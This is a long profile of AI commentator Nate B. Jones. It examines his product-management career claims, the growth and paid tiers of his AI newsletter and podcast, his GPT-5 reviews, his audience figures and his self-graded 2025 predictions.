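# Nate B. Jones: from product management to AI commentary

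## The product career before the commentary

Nate B. Jones is an American product manager who became a commentator on artificial intelligence. He writes Nate's Newsletter and publishes a video and podcast series, AI News & Strategy Daily, for people deciding how they and their companies will use AI. He offers his advice as someone who has built and run software products, so his work history is much of the reason for his audience to trust him.

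Product management is the job of deciding what a software product should do and coordinating the engineers, designers and business staff who build it. A product manager usually writes little of the code. Much of the work is refusing requests. In an interview with Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems (*Agent Wars*, 2025), Jones recalled that product managers of the 2010s, himself among them, learned to sell every customer the same product and turn down requests for special versions. The work a product manager does accept goes into a "roadmap", the plan of what the team will build and in what order.

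His newsletter runs on Substack, a platform where writers send newsletters by email and charge for some or all of them. In its feed, titled *Nate's Substack*, he addresses "practitioners and leaders who are past the hype and ready to build". Much of what he teaches them concerns prompts, the written instructions that users give an AI model, and agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In CXOTalk's *AI Prompting for Business Leaders*, he described prompting as a mix of engineering principles and the clear statement of intent found in a strong executive brief. In the Fiddler interview, he defined an agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) "plus tools, plus guidance".

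Some of his teaching is for product managers, his old profession. Maven, which hosts live online courses, offers several of his free lessons. The titles in Maven's *Learn directly from Nate B Jones* include "3 AI Workflows to Become a 10x PM" (product manager).

### The claims in the channel trailer

Jones made his broadest claims about his career in a 43-second trailer for his YouTube channel, which he presented as a place for career lessons and technology news. Learning Library's *Tech Career Hacks with Nate Jones* has an undated transcript of the trailer. In it, he calls himself "a 20-year product management veteran" who "came up through Amazon". He says he has also founded a startup, been through "the alphabet soup of startups" from seed stage to Series D, and "done private equity". He names no employer other than Amazon and gives no dates.

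Seed and Series A, B, C and D are rounds of investment. A seed round is the first substantial sum that a young company raises from outsiders, often before it has many customers or even a finished product. In each later round, the company sells new shares, usually raising more money than before and, if it is growing, charging a higher price per share. A seed-stage company may have five employees and one product that changes every week. By Series D, there are often hundreds of employees, several product teams and customers who complain when something breaks. Jones is telling viewers that he has worked at companies of very different size and maturity.

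The claim that Jones has "done" private equity rests on a few words in the trailer. It appears neither in the biography he wrote for Maven nor in the ones CXOTalk has used to introduce him. A private equity firm typically buys a controlling stake in an established company, often with borrowed money, tries to raise its profits over some years and then sells it. The claim could mean that Jones worked for such a firm, advised one, or ran product at a company that one owned. The last seems likeliest for a career product manager, but that is a guess.

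### The business before Amazon

The founding claim has slightly more support. In Maven's *AI Career Accelerator*, the page for a course he taught in January 2025, Jones wrote that his years in the field had included "building, leading product teams, and even founding", but he did not say what he had founded. More detail appeared in 2026 on CXOTalk, an interview series for business and technology executives hosted by the industry analyst Michael Krigsman. According to the biography in CXOTalk's *Nate B. Jones*, he had an e-commerce business of his own before he joined Amazon. He bootstrapped it and took it from an idea to "product-market fit".

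Bootstrapping a business means funding it with the founder's own money and the first sales, without outside investors. A startup has product-market fit when enough customers want its product that it sells without constant pushing. There is no agreed threshold, and founders generally decide for themselves when they have reached it. A shop with a few hundred loyal customers might qualify. CXOTalk does not name the business or report what it sold, when it did so, or how it ended.

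The 2026 biography helps clarify the order of events. In the trailer, Jones's phrase "came up through Amazon" could suggest that Amazon came first, but he doesn't say so. The summary above Learning Library's transcript says that he began his career at Amazon and later founded a startup. If the startup he had in mind is the e-commerce business, the summary has the order backwards.

A bootstrapped company takes no outside investment, so it has no Series A or Series D. Jones must therefore have gained his experience of funding rounds at other companies, presumably as an employee. Neither the trailer nor the biographies name those companies.

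### Head of Product, and of what

Amazon is the best-known employer in Jones's history, and the one hosts mention first. When he first appeared on Krigsman's programme, in May 2025, the biography in CXOTalk's *Inside the AI Arms Race* called him former Head of Product for Amazon Prime Video. According to the biography, he had guided the worldwide roadmap, the data infrastructure and "customer-experience innovation for artwork", and the results had reached over 200 million viewers. CXOTalk reused the same wording that autumn to announce another conversation with him.

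The 2026 biography keeps the title and says that he led "roadmap, data infrastructure, and customer experience work", but it no longer mentions the artwork or the 200 million viewers. The page for CXOTalk's July episode, *Why AI Pilots Stall* (2026), describes the job even more briefly, saying that Jones "led product for Amazon Prime Video".

On a streaming service, artwork means the pictures that represent each film or series, such as the tile in a row of suggestions or the wide image behind the title on its own page. These pictures have a large influence on what people watch, because a viewer scrolling past hundreds of titles gives each one a second or so. Managing them is also a sizeable software problem. In a job advertisement, Amazon describes Prime Video as one app on thousands of devices, with more than 10,000 content partners supplying it. Every title needs images that fit both televisions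 and phones, and somebody has to store all the versions, catch the wrong ones and find out which of them make people press play. A product manager in charge of artwork would need a roadmap and data infrastructure, and would spend a lot of time on customer experience.

In the 2025 sentence, "for artwork" can modify the whole list or only its last item, "customer-experience innovation", and the two readings describe different jobs. If it modifies the whole list, Jones ran product for artwork, within a much larger service. If it modifies only the last item, he set the roadmap for Prime Video in general, and artwork was one of the things he improved. The narrower job is the more natural reading, because someone who had run the entire service would have had search, playback, live sport and subscriptions to mention before artwork. The 2026 text drops "for artwork", so its readers have no reason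 to think of anything but the larger job.

The change may be ordinary editing rather than deliberate inflation. Speakers usually supply the original text of their biographies, and both they and their hosts trim it. The 2026 version also has to fit in new material, including a passage on the "harness", Jones's word for what a company builds around a model. Whoever cut the artwork may have thought it an odd detail for an audience of executives.

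The title "Head of Product" doesn't settle the matter either, because people at Amazon hold it for much less than a whole service. The advertisement that describes the app is for a "Head of Product" on Prime Video's Partner Experience team. The job is to run the platform that studios and individual creators use to deliver and promote their titles, which includes setting its roadmap, answering for measures such as partner retention, and coaching a team of product managers. The post is senior but covers only one part of Prime Video. Metacast's *Inside Amazon's AI video generator* (2025) identifies Kabir Bedi as Head of Product for Image and Video Generation at Amazon Ads. The AI Accelerator Institute lists a Head of Product Strategy for generative AI at Prime Video and Amazon Studios.

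A head of product for Prime Video artwork would fit among these. Someone who had held that post could shorten it to "Head of Product for Amazon Prime Video" without making anything up, although most listeners would imagine a bigger job. The advertisement concerns a different team, so it shows how Amazon uses the title but not what Jones's own post was.

His Maven biography points weakly the same way. In it he mentions neither Prime Video nor the title, but he says he has "deployed computer vision models" at Amazon. Computer vision is software that recognises what is in an image, and artwork is an obvious use for it. A model can look for a usable still in a two-hour film, or crop a poster for a phone without cutting off the lead actor's face. Jones does not say his models did this. But his statement about computer vision is the most specific technical claim he makes about his time at Amazon,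 and it fits a product manager working closely on one problem better than an executive in charge of the whole service.

The figure of 200 million viewers is roughly the size of the audience that the service already had, because practically everyone who opens a streaming app sees its artwork. It does not show how many people worked for Jones or whether viewers found something to watch more often after his changes. Product managers normally support claims of good work with a result such as a rise in the share of visits that end with someone pressing play, but CXOTalk's biographies do not include one.

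These details all come from Jones or from hosts introducing him. Neither Maven nor CXOTalk cites Amazon, a former manager or a colleague in support, which is ordinary for a course page or a guest biography and no reason to doubt that he worked there. He has named Amazon for years in front of a large audience, some of whom must work there too, so a wholly invented job would be risky to keep repeating. The audience is a weaker check on the scope of the job, since few outsiders could tell whether he headed one Prime Video team or product for all of Prime Video.

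### Missing dates and unnamed employers

Jones has given two different lengths for his career. In the trailer it is 20 years. On the Maven course page it is "more than 15 years", and his headline in *The AI Career Playbook*, a free Maven lesson he taught with Shyvee Shi of Microsoft, gives "15+ yrs in tech". These look like round numbers and are compatible, but they suggest different starting points. The 15-year figure implies a start around 2009, and the 20-year figure implies one several years earlier if he recorded the trailer at about the same time. He may also have been counting different things. In the trailer he applies the 20 years first to product management and a few sentences later to "tech" in general, which would include the e-commerce business and any other early job.

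His remark to Fiddler's host about what product managers learned in the 2010s puts him in the profession during that decade. But the trailer, the Maven biography and CXOTalk's introductions don't give the years he joined and left Amazon, so a reader cannot tell how long he held the Prime Video post or how recent his experience of a very large company is.

Jones has mentioned a few other details of his career in interviews, mostly in passing. In his May 2025 conversation with Krigsman, he said he had joked for more than a decade "from a MarTech perspective" (martech is software for marketing departments) that you should never bet against marketers and Excel. Asked later about privacy, he said that nobody who had worked in ad tech, the business of placing and tracking online advertisements, would still think of the internet as private. He also referred to his training in Kaizen, a Japanese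 approach to improving a process in many small steps, and told Fiddler's host that he had managed product managers who came from advanced manufacturing. These remarks deserve slightly more weight than a line in a biography, because he made them while explaining something else. They suggest that he spent part of his career in marketing and advertising software, which his official introductions don't mention.

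Jones may have worked during this period at Rockerbox, which makes software that helps marketers measure what their advertising achieves. That would fit his talk of martech. The show notes for Talking AI's *The New Era of AI Reasoning with Nate Jones*, a podcast episode that HatchWorks published in March 2025, link to Rockerbox's website directly above the links to Jones's own accounts. The link is unexplained, and could just as well be a favour or a mistake. A month before the episode, Axios' *DoubleVerify to acquire Rockerbox in $85M deal* (2025) reported the company's pending sale and put its staff at about 50.

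Even if Jones did work at Rockerbox, that would not account for the later funding rounds. Its chief executive, Ron Jacobson, told Axios that the company was "relatively bootstrapped", with some money from angel investors, who are individuals backing young companies with their own money.

Near the top of the Maven course page, Jones lists Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft as companies whose "tech leaders" he has coached, not as his employers. He also wrote there that he had worked "for thousands of hours as a career coach and a product exec", without saying how the hours divide between the two.

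## From career advice to a daily AI newsletter, to the end of 2025

In the trailer for his YouTube channel, Jones presented himself first as a career guide. According to Learning Library's transcript, he offered to help viewers "win in today's market" and listed his subjects as job transitions, careers, promotions and, last, AI and technology news. The trailer is undated, but he probably recorded it before his newsletter existed, or at least before it mattered much to him, because he sent viewers to TikTok and LinkedIn and did not mention Substack.

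By the end of 2025 he was publishing more than one newsletter post a day, nearly all about AI. He still gave career advice, but most of it was now about how AI would affect people's jobs.

### When the newsletter began

In a post on 21 May 2026, Jones wrote that the latest jump in AI agents' abilities was the largest he had seen in "two years" of this work. Taken literally, that means he started in spring 2024.

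The size of the archive is compatible with that date but doesn't establish it. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 401 issues of Nate's Substack, the newest from early December 2025. Jones had published 308 posts in 2025 by then, which leaves about 93 from earlier years if Reletter's count and its list of issues date from the same day. In the first half of 2025 he published between five and six posts a week. At that pace, 93 posts would take about four months, so the newsletter would have started around September 2024. A spring start would mean roughly three posts a week, which is plausible for someone writing alongside a job. He may also have been counting from his first videos about AI rather than his first newsletter.

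The date when commentary became his main work is less clear. His author line on Reletter still lists him as "VP Product", writing about "product, tech, and life". People forget to update such lines, so this one is weak evidence of his job in December 2025. But it suggests that he started the newsletter while he was a product executive and did not plan it as an AI publication.

Other evidence suggests the change was gradual. In March 2025 the host of Talking AI introduced him as an AI expert and "popular TikTok personality". In May he wrote two posts about a product he was building himself, and by September he was mentioning clients who used his prompts. Jones gives no date or reason for the move in any of these sources. Commentary may never have been his only work, since CXOTalk's 2026 biography also describes him as an adviser to large companies, start-ups and banks.

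### What he published in 2025

*Sitemap* (2025), a page on Jones's Substack, lists the titles of all the year's posts. There are 334, and three appear twice because Jones reissued a guide to résumés, a guide for parents and a job-by-job forecast for 2026. The reissues came on three successive weekends in November and December, each directly before a Sunday post, presumably to fill a Saturday.

In the first months of the year he wrote many essays, including *AI and The Soft Loss of Solitude* and *Transformers—a Love Letter to a New Way of Computing*. He also wrote about the business of AI, including Nvidia's chip software and Apple's slow progress, and reviewed new models, often within a day or two of release. Late in January he published a post on benchmarks because OpenAI's o3-mini was "(probably) out tomorrow", and two posts later he published a complete guide to the model.

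The table sorts the first 50 and last 50 titles of the year by the main thing each offers. A title about a newly released model or product counts as a review even if Jones attached prompts to it.

| Type of post | First 50 titles (January to March) | Last 50 titles (mid-November to December) |
|---|---|---|
| Model or product review | 7 | 8 |
| Prompt kit or prompting lesson | 4 | 9 |
| Career guide | 2 | 3 |
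| Business briefing | 0 | 7 |
| News summary | 0 | 4 |
| Essays, how-to guides and everything else | 37 | 19 |

Another reader might label several of these titles differently, but the fall in the bottom row, from 37 to 19, is too large to come from a few disputed cases. Model reviews remained about the same share of Jones's posts. He replaced a large share of the essays and general guides with posts that had a fixed format and an obvious use at work.

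The word "prompt" appears, in some form, in 6 of the first 50 titles and 31 of the last 50. The change came suddenly, around the end of September. Of the 23 titles from 7 to 28 September, 5 contain the word. From then to the end of the year, it appears in 65 of 101 titles, or 62 of 88 excluding the Sunday briefings. Many of these titles include the number of prompts, such as 18 for Excel or 82 for making images. Jones joked about the habit in October, ending one title with "(Yes With 27 Prompts lol)".

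Part of this change was only in the headlines, since Jones had been giving readers prompts for months before he made them the main selling point. On Nate's home page on 25 September, the summary of a guide to starting a side business offered more than 15 prompts, and the summary of an interview guide offered a "prompt stack", but neither title mentioned them.

Around the middle of the year, Jones made a list of his favourite posts from the newsletter. The copy that another Substack reposted as *Where to Start with LLM and AI* sorts 32 posts under six headings. Prompting has the most, with nine, followed by jobs with six. The jobs posts include a résumé guide, advice for people worried about being replaced, and a piece on the new jobs that AI might create. The advice resembles the career coaching in the trailer, but AI is now the reason for nearly all of it.

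The eight posts Jones published from 19 to 25 September show the same mixture. They covered a side business run with ChatGPT, the week's news, getting a first job in technology, buying AI for a company, job interviews, principles for building agents, an agent builder from the software company Notion, and an app that searches job postings for clues to a company's plans. At least two of the posts were still for readers who followed him for career advice.

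### A community and a Sunday briefing

Two lasting changes came in the last week of June 2025. On 25 June Jones invited readers to a new community on Discord, a chat service where members talk in separate channels. He announced it casually ("We now have a discord guys") in a post that was half about Meta's AI strategy. Until then his readers had mainly met one another in the comments under his posts. On Discord they could start their own conversations, including about problems he had not written about that day.

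Four days later he published the first Executive Briefing, his Sunday newsletter for business leaders, on how the European Union would enforce its AI Act. The sitemap has no dates, but counting back through the Sunday schedule gives 29 June. Another 25 briefings followed by the end of the year, the last on 28 December according to Personal Learnings' *Nate's Newsletter*, an index compiled by a reader. In those six months, 6 July was the only Sunday without a post under the Executive Briefing heading, and he probably published *The Executive Guide to Not Bullsh\*tting About AI* that day instead.

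The briefings covered questions that individual ChatGPT users rarely have: which roles a company lacks, how to choose a supplier, and how to limit the damage from false answers. Jones now wrote one day a week for the people who decide what a company buys, and on the other six days mostly for the people who had to use it. His output also rose. He published 140 posts before the first briefing and 194 from that day on, or slightly more than seven a week.

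### GPT-5, from the first guide to the manual

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how Jones covered a single event. In late June, between the Discord invitation and the first briefing, he published *Ready for ChatGPT-5*, a guide with 39 prompts. The guide is 139 pages long according to its title and about 145 according to its text. GPT-5 was not yet available, so Jones wrote the prompts for the leading models of the time and checked them against 18 published prompting guides. He argued that the prompts should carry over to GPT-5 because they relied on what the models had in common, which was reasonable, but he had no way to test it.

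In the first week of August, he published two more posts before the launch. He warned companies in one that the new model would not fix a bad AI strategy, and offered a 60-page guide to prompting in the other.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. Users no longer had to pick a model, but they had less control over which one answered.

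Jones's written review came out the next day. In the accompanying video, which Learning Library transcribed as *ChatGPT‑5 Review*, he describes several tests. He asked GPT-5 for an app that would plan a trip to Japan around ramen, temples or hot springs. In Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code, the model built a working app with real destinations. He then gave it the same prompt in Lovable, a separate tool for building apps, and got a nearly blank screen, which he graded "a complete fail".

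His hardest test used three spreadsheet files about a company's staff and projects, which he made as bad as he could. The files contradicted one another, followed no common format, and contained duplicates and a SQL injection, which is text written so that a database will run it as a command. The model had to work out how many people were on the team, prepare a clear account for the board, and notice the injection without being told about it.

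He ran the test on Claude Code, on OpenAI's older o3 and o3 Pro, and in four ways on GPT-5. GPT-5 on its default setting came last. GPT-5 with the "think hard" button pressed came first, closely followed by GPT-5 with those words typed into the prompt. He gave both an A minus and everything else a B or worse. He concluded that prompting mattered more than ever, and that "properly prompted" GPT-5 was the best model in the world.

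The grades are a weak basis for ranking the models, because Jones wrote the test, marked it himself and used one set of files. His finding about the settings is more convincing because it fits OpenAI's description of the router, in which an explicit request for more thought should send a question to the reasoning model.

On 8 August the programmer Simon Willison (2025) republished an update from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the automatic switcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" on the 7th, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Jones seems to have done much of his testing that day, so the default setting may have come last partly because the switcher was broken. The A minus for the typed version counts somewhat against this, since a broken switcher would presumably have ignored the typed words too.

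Jones discussed the outage on 9 August in a free post, *GPT-5 at Scale* (2025), but did not connect it with his own results. He said the problems had not changed his view of the model. He argued that physical products such as the iPhone become more reliable as a company makes more of them, while AI systems become more fragile as more people use them. He gave four causes: routing errors, small differences between machines, the variety of requests after a worldwide launch, and stored settings that become inconsistent across servers. Altman's statement supports the first. Jones offered no measurements for the other three, so they are better read as informed guesses.

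He was more persuasive about the users. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o, the older model that OpenAI had withdrawn without warning, and Jones thought companies would have to plan for that attachment when they replaced a model. He also compared the two models on a website that hid their names, and preferred GPT-5 nine times out of ten, though that was only one person's taste. He still thought OpenAI had removed the old models too fast. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), published on 12 August, likewise described strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers alongside complaints about basic tasks and the loss of GPT-4o.

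The next Executive Briefing, on 10 August, was a plan for introducing GPT-5 in a company. Over the following days Jones wrote about personalising the model, building an app with it in 25 minutes, and the faults of its Pro version. In *Cracking the Agent Code* he examined GPT-5's leaked system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. He argued that GPT-5 tends to act immediately where earlier models asked questions first, so users have to specify what they want at the start. Six of his eight posts between the review and the briefing of 17 August were about GPT-5.

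In early September his readers were still struggling with GPT-5. Jones opened *The ChatGPT-5 Prompting Manual* with the line "My inbox has become a GPT-5 support group" and said hundreds of people had written to him. He blamed the router, because slightly different wording could change where it sent a request, and OpenAI, for not teaching people how to use the model. Paying subscribers got nine templates and a "meta-prompt", which rewrites a vague request in a form the model handles better. Jones said these came from thousands of tests, but he gave no results in the free opening.

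In his June guide, Jones had told readers that his 39 prompts should set them up for GPT-5, but in September he told them that the model was "fundamentally different from what came before". He had learned something in between, and his new advice was based on using the model. Still, subscribers who bought the guide to prepare for GPT-5 might fairly have wondered why they needed the manual too.

By then, other writers were using Jones's advice. In its guide to GPT-5, the workplace publication FlexOS drew on "field reports" from prompt writers its author trusted, including Jones. In November, Jones repeated the approach more quickly with Google's Gemini 3. He published first impressions labeled as launch-day coverage and promised more the next day. His next two posts tested the model and compared it with ChatGPT 5.1.

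### Interviews at OpenAI

Late in the year, Jones began to get access to people inside the companies he covered. In November he published an interview with OpenAI's head of engineering for Atlas, its web browser. In December he published *Inside OpenAI's Codex Team*, about how the group behind the company's coding agent works, and attached six prompts for readers who wanted to copy the group's methods.

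This kind of access gives a reviewer better information, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Judging by their titles, Jones's posts from around the time of the interviews were not obviously softer on OpenAI. Days before the Atlas interview, he warned readers about a ChatGPT security flaw that he said OpenAI had not fixed. In the week of the Codex post, he devoted his Sunday briefing to whether OpenAI was a bubble.

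## Podcast, paid tiers and a slower newsletter in 2026

Early in 2026, Jones added a podcast to his newsletter and videos. The episodes are the audio from his YouTube videos. On the show's Apple Podcasts page, he says the series is for "the AI curious, builders & executives" and promises methods tested in real organisations that they can use immediately.

Pod Engine's podcast directory page, *AI News & Strategy Daily with Nate B. Jones* (2026), dates the first episode to 27 January 2026. Another directory, Rephonic, listed 53 episodes when it gave the show's age as 24 days, and PodStatus listed 56 on 12 March, so Rephonic's figures imply a launch around the middle of February. Jones may have opened the feed then and given the first episodes earlier dates, or Rephonic may have counted the show's age from the day it found the show.

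Jones released more than one podcast episode a day at first, and at least some of them were old videos. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Agree on One Thing (Finally)* (2026), an episode dated 24 February, covers ten stories "as we enter 2026", including Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus, so he probably recorded it in early January.

Jones probably chose the YouTube series' present name between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. The series had that name by the time the podcast appeared, but in the old channel trailer Jones promised career lessons, and when Michael Krigsman introduced him on CXOTalk in June 2025, Krigsman mentioned TikTok followers and no named show.

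Once he had used up the old videos, Jones released episodes daily for a while. The show's Podbean page had 85 episodes on 11 April, 29 more than a month earlier. Pod Engine listed 223 on 11 November, an average of about four and a half new episodes a week since April, although Jones still promised new videos every day in the show's description.

### Two paid posts from May 2026

Jones uses the free podcast and videos to send people to the newsletter. On an Acast page of nine episodes from spring 2026, eight of the descriptions link to a Substack post on the same subject. On the show's Castbox page, he labels the link for a video about coding tools "Full Story w/ Prompts", and viewers get the argument from the video but have to go to Substack for the prompts.

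A post that Jones published on 26 May shows where the free part of the newsletter stops. Its title describes a problem, followed by an offer, "Grab the 3 prompts that make it your team's." In the free opening of about 350 words, Jones reports that 5,938 employees of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, worked with the same AI agent in a single month, all where colleagues could watch. At most companies, he argues, a good prompt stays in one person's chat history, so others have to work out the same thing again. The free opening also includes the post's main idea, that Shopify's agent runs only in public.

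A five-item list headed "Here's what's inside" comes next. The first three items promise to explain what Shopify built, why a library of prompts is not enough, and how to decide which work should stay private. The fourth is a setup that a team can supposedly run in 90 minutes, with measures of whether people are learning from it. The last is the prompt kit, in which one prompt turns a messy AI session into a post for colleagues, another sorts what is safe to share, and a third helps senior staff work in public without looking staged.

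The free text ends below the list, at a box for an email address with the line "Subscribers get all posts like these!" By then a reader knows what Jones recommends and could try it without paying. Subscribers are mostly paying for the details and for prompts that save them some work. Whether the kit is worth the money depends on how good those prompts are, and the free text doesn't include a sample.

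The Sunday post two days earlier, an Executive Briefing on contracts with AI suppliers, has the same structure but is written for a different buyer. Jones begins with Microsoft, which he says plans to spend about $190 billion in a year and still expects to run short of computing capacity. He concludes that a company that buys AI now has something closer to a supply contract than a software licence, so it should get promises of capacity and a fallback in writing.

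The paid part of the briefing includes three "instruments" to use before a budget meeting:

- an audit of the supplier's contract, with wording to ask for;
- a forecast of demand in tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use, instead of in user accounts;
- a check for simple work that the company is sending to expensive models.

This post is for members of the Executive Circle, his higher subscription tier, and the box under it has instructions for other readers on changing their plan. Ordinary paying subscribers therefore can't read the Sunday briefings without upgrading. The two tiers are mainly for people with different jobs. Jones wrote the 26 May post for anyone who works in a team, and the briefing for people who sign contracts or prepare budgets.

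Neither post gives a price for either tier. Without prices or the number of paying readers, outsiders can't estimate what the newsletter earns.

### Advice, courses and advertising

Jones also advises executive teams on where AI will pay for itself and who is responsible when an agent goes wrong, according to CXOTalk's 2026 biography. In his July 2026 CXOTalk interview, he said he speaks to the chief executive first, then to the other top managers, and encourages them to use coding agents such as Claude Code themselves. He also spends time with directors and senior middle managers, because he thinks a project fails if they don't support it. He didn't name any clients or say what he charges.

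The newsletter and the advisory work probably help each other. A briefing on supplier contracts is a good advertisement for an adviser, and conversations with executives give Jones something to write about. This arrangement also gives him a financial interest in companies believing that AI is hard to introduce and worth the trouble. His advice may still be right, but readers should know about the interest.

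He aimed his teaching at individuals. His three-week Maven course in January 2025 had four two-hour lessons, a day for showing projects and an optional question session, with an expected workload of five to seven hours a week. Students used tools such as Claude and Replit, built a project and wrote a career plan. Maven no longer offers the course. The *Lightning Lessons* section of his Maven profile, which also lists his free classes, shows a rating of 4.6 out of 5 for the course, based on 46 ratings.

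Jones was due to teach a one-day class on 14 May 2025 for Training Camp, a company that sells technical courses. *Learn AI with Nate B. Jones in a One-Day Accelerator Bootcamp* (2025) offers eight hours of live teaching and practice, with access to the recording for 180 days. Training Camp lists no price on the page but tells students that many employers will reimburse them.

Training Camp also says that Jones has trained teams at Toyota and Chase, which would make them the only clients anyone has named. The page is advertising, though, and carelessly edited in places. A sentence that Jones wrote about himself for Maven appears under a heading about what students think of his courses.

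In the spring descriptions on Acast, Jones promotes his newsletter and mentions no sponsor. He may earn advertising money from both Acast, which sells ads for podcasts, and YouTube, which shares ad revenue with large channels, but neither he nor Krigsman mentions such income.

### How many people follow him

Nearly all the audience figures come from CXOTalk, which presumably got them from Jones or his public profiles.

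| Date | Source | YouTube | TikTok | All platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CXOTalk, biography | not given | more than 250,000 | not given |
| May 2025 | Training Camp | not given | more than 3 million | not given |
| June 2025 | CXOTalk, Krigsman's introduction | not given | nearly 300,000 | not given |
| 2026 | CXOTalk, biography | more than 300,000 | more than 450,000 | not given |
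| July 2026 | CXOTalk, episode page and introduction | more than 300,000 | nearly 500,000 | "almost a million" |

Training Camp's figure is about ten times CXOTalk's for the same spring. It is implausibly high for his TikTok following, since he had fewer than half a million followers there a year later. Someone may have mistakenly turned 300,000 into 3 million, or counted views instead of followers.

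The CXOTalk figures are more consistent. They show his TikTok following growing by roughly two-thirds between June 2025 and July 2026. They can't be used to calculate his YouTube growth because the 2025 introductions didn't include a YouTube figure.

In July 2026 Jones had about 800,000 followers across TikTok and YouTube, up to 200,000 fewer than Krigsman's "almost a million". Jones's followers on LinkedIn and X could account for some of the difference, and Krigsman may have been rounding up. All these totals count people twice if they follow Jones on both TikTok and YouTube, so the number of separate people is lower.

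The podcast looks like a much smaller outlet. Pod Engine found 34 ratings on Apple's American store, averaging 4.9 out of 5, and 42 on Spotify, averaging 4.8. Few listeners rate shows, so these counts can't be used to estimate the size of the audience. Rephonic's early snapshot ranked it 99th among business podcasts on Apple's Irish chart, 161st in Canada and 236th in Britain, which is respectable for a show a few weeks old.

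None of these people has to pay Jones. Following him on TikTok takes one tap, and someone who saw a single video a year ago still counts. The audience for his paid posts must be far smaller, but neither he nor CXOTalk has given its size.

### Fewer newsletters from June 2026

On 1 June 2026 Jones told subscribers that he would stop writing almost every day. In *Why I’m moving this Substack from daily coverage to deeper weekly work*, he said the daily pace had suited a period when a new model could change the practical answer to a question within hours. He thought that period was ending. Good models and agents were now available, and a prototype or a draft was getting cheaper to make every month. People found it hard to decide what to build and to use the tools well, and he did not think daily news could teach them that. Some readers had also asked for fewer emails.

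The new schedule has three main pieces a week: an in-depth look at the most important AI story, a "build" that guides readers through making something on their own computer, and the Executive Briefing, which is still for the higher tier. Jones said he would still cover a major release separately, but only if it changed how people should work.

Jones now promised ordinary paying subscribers two posts a week, plus occasional urgent news, down from about six a week in the second half of 2025. Executive Circle members lost as many posts but kept what they paid extra for. Jones told one subscriber that the tiers would become more distinct.

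Paying subscribers got a new workspace on Slack, the office chat service. Jones wanted a place where they could find one another and ask for help between posts, because good conversations in replies and private messages kept disappearing. He had given much the same readers a Discord community a year earlier, and he did not explain what would happen to it.

Many readers welcomed the change, some because they had been unable to keep up. One subscriber complained that the promised builds seemed to require a separate subscription called Zero to AI. Jones has the most reason to charge extra for the hands-on guides, because they are the part of the new schedule that readers can least easily get elsewhere.

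For the first weeks, he had promised a full guide to OpenAI's Codex, a dashboard showing a user's token use, and a close look at Anthropic's Claude 4.8. The show's Acast page in June has episodes on all three. Podfriend's *AI News & Strategy Daily with Nate B. Jones* (2026) dates the dashboard episode to 5 June, four days after the announcement. In the Claude episode, Jones said the new model came first on his own benchmark but that he would not use it for everything. He aimed the Codex episode at people who don't write code and referred them to Substack for the full post.

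These episodes show that he covered the subjects quickly. They are weaker evidence that he kept to three newsletter pieces a week afterwards, since he also makes videos with no matching post. Four of the seven episodes on the June page cover other subjects, including one on how to prove your value at work, which is close to the career advice he started with.

Jones told a reader that he would still post every day on TikTok and X, and that his YouTube videos would follow a separate schedule that was not daily. The podcast count is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish whether he slowed down in June or at some other time after April.

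The videos also continued to cover current news. Pod Engine lists episodes from 8, 10 and 11 November on opposition to data centres, who gets Nvidia's chips, and whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is worth its price.

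## What he has argued about AI adoption and AI risk

### Seventeen predictions for 2025

In January 2025 Jones made 17 predictions for the year, and in August he graded them on video. He gave himself seven hits, six partial hits and four misses, according to Learning Library's transcript, *2025 AI Prediction Scorecard*. The table shows seven of the 17 predictions.

| Prediction | His grade | His reason in August |
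|---|---|---|
| AI creators compete openly with human ones | Hit | Some were earning about $10,000 a month |
| Memory changes what AI products can do | Hit | ChatGPT and Claude were both adding it |
| Fakes cause an "authentication crisis", including fraud with a chief executive's cloned voice | Hit | Deepfakes had become easy to make, though he knew of no such fraud |
| A big technology company gets agents so wrong that it loses billions in market value | Partial | Companies were pulling back from agents, but he could not prove a loss |
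| A new kind of AI device appears | Partial | He now expected it late in 2026 |
| Humanoid robots have their "iPhone moment" | Miss | They were still a year or two away |
| Somebody holds an AI wedding | Miss | He had seen no sign of one anywhere |

He was candid about his misses, but he graded inconsistently. His predictions about agents and fakes each combined a general trend with a specific event. In both cases he thought the trend had arrived but the event had not, yet he marked one a partial and the other a hit. He also cited complaints about losing GPT-4o as support for his prediction about AI voices, though they were largely about how the model wrote. He supported several other grades with figures, such as 40% of Instagram feeds being heavily influenced by AI, without naming a source.

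The annual State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, but under stricter rules. Each forecast has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and its wording never changes after publication (State of AI Report, *Predictions*, 2026). Jones's prediction that the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "get weird" would not meet those rules, and he admitted that his grade depended on what counts as weird. The State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts and scores 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. By the same measures, Jones scores 41% and 59%. The totals are close, but his predictions were easier to grade generously, and he graded them with four months of the year left.

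In August 2025 Jones expected a period of disappointment with AI agents, because he thought the supply of people who could build a good one was at most a tenth of the demand. By May 2026 he was describing the biggest jump in agents' abilities he had seen. He had been right that companies were struggling, but the technology still improved quickly.

He also listed three things he should have predicted: users' attachment to particular models, the importance of code to every major lab, and the spread of good open models as Meta's Llama declined. It is surprising that he missed the second, since he had spent his career working alongside software engineers.

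### Choosing models and writing prompts

In his May 2025 conversation with Krigsman on CXOTalk, Jones argued that most people would soon stop noticing improvements in AI models, because a model becomes good enough for someone's ordinary work long before it reaches the limit of what models can do. He called this "task saturation." Jones described a friend who knew OpenAI's o3 was supposed to be better than GPT-4o but could not feel the difference in his own tasks.

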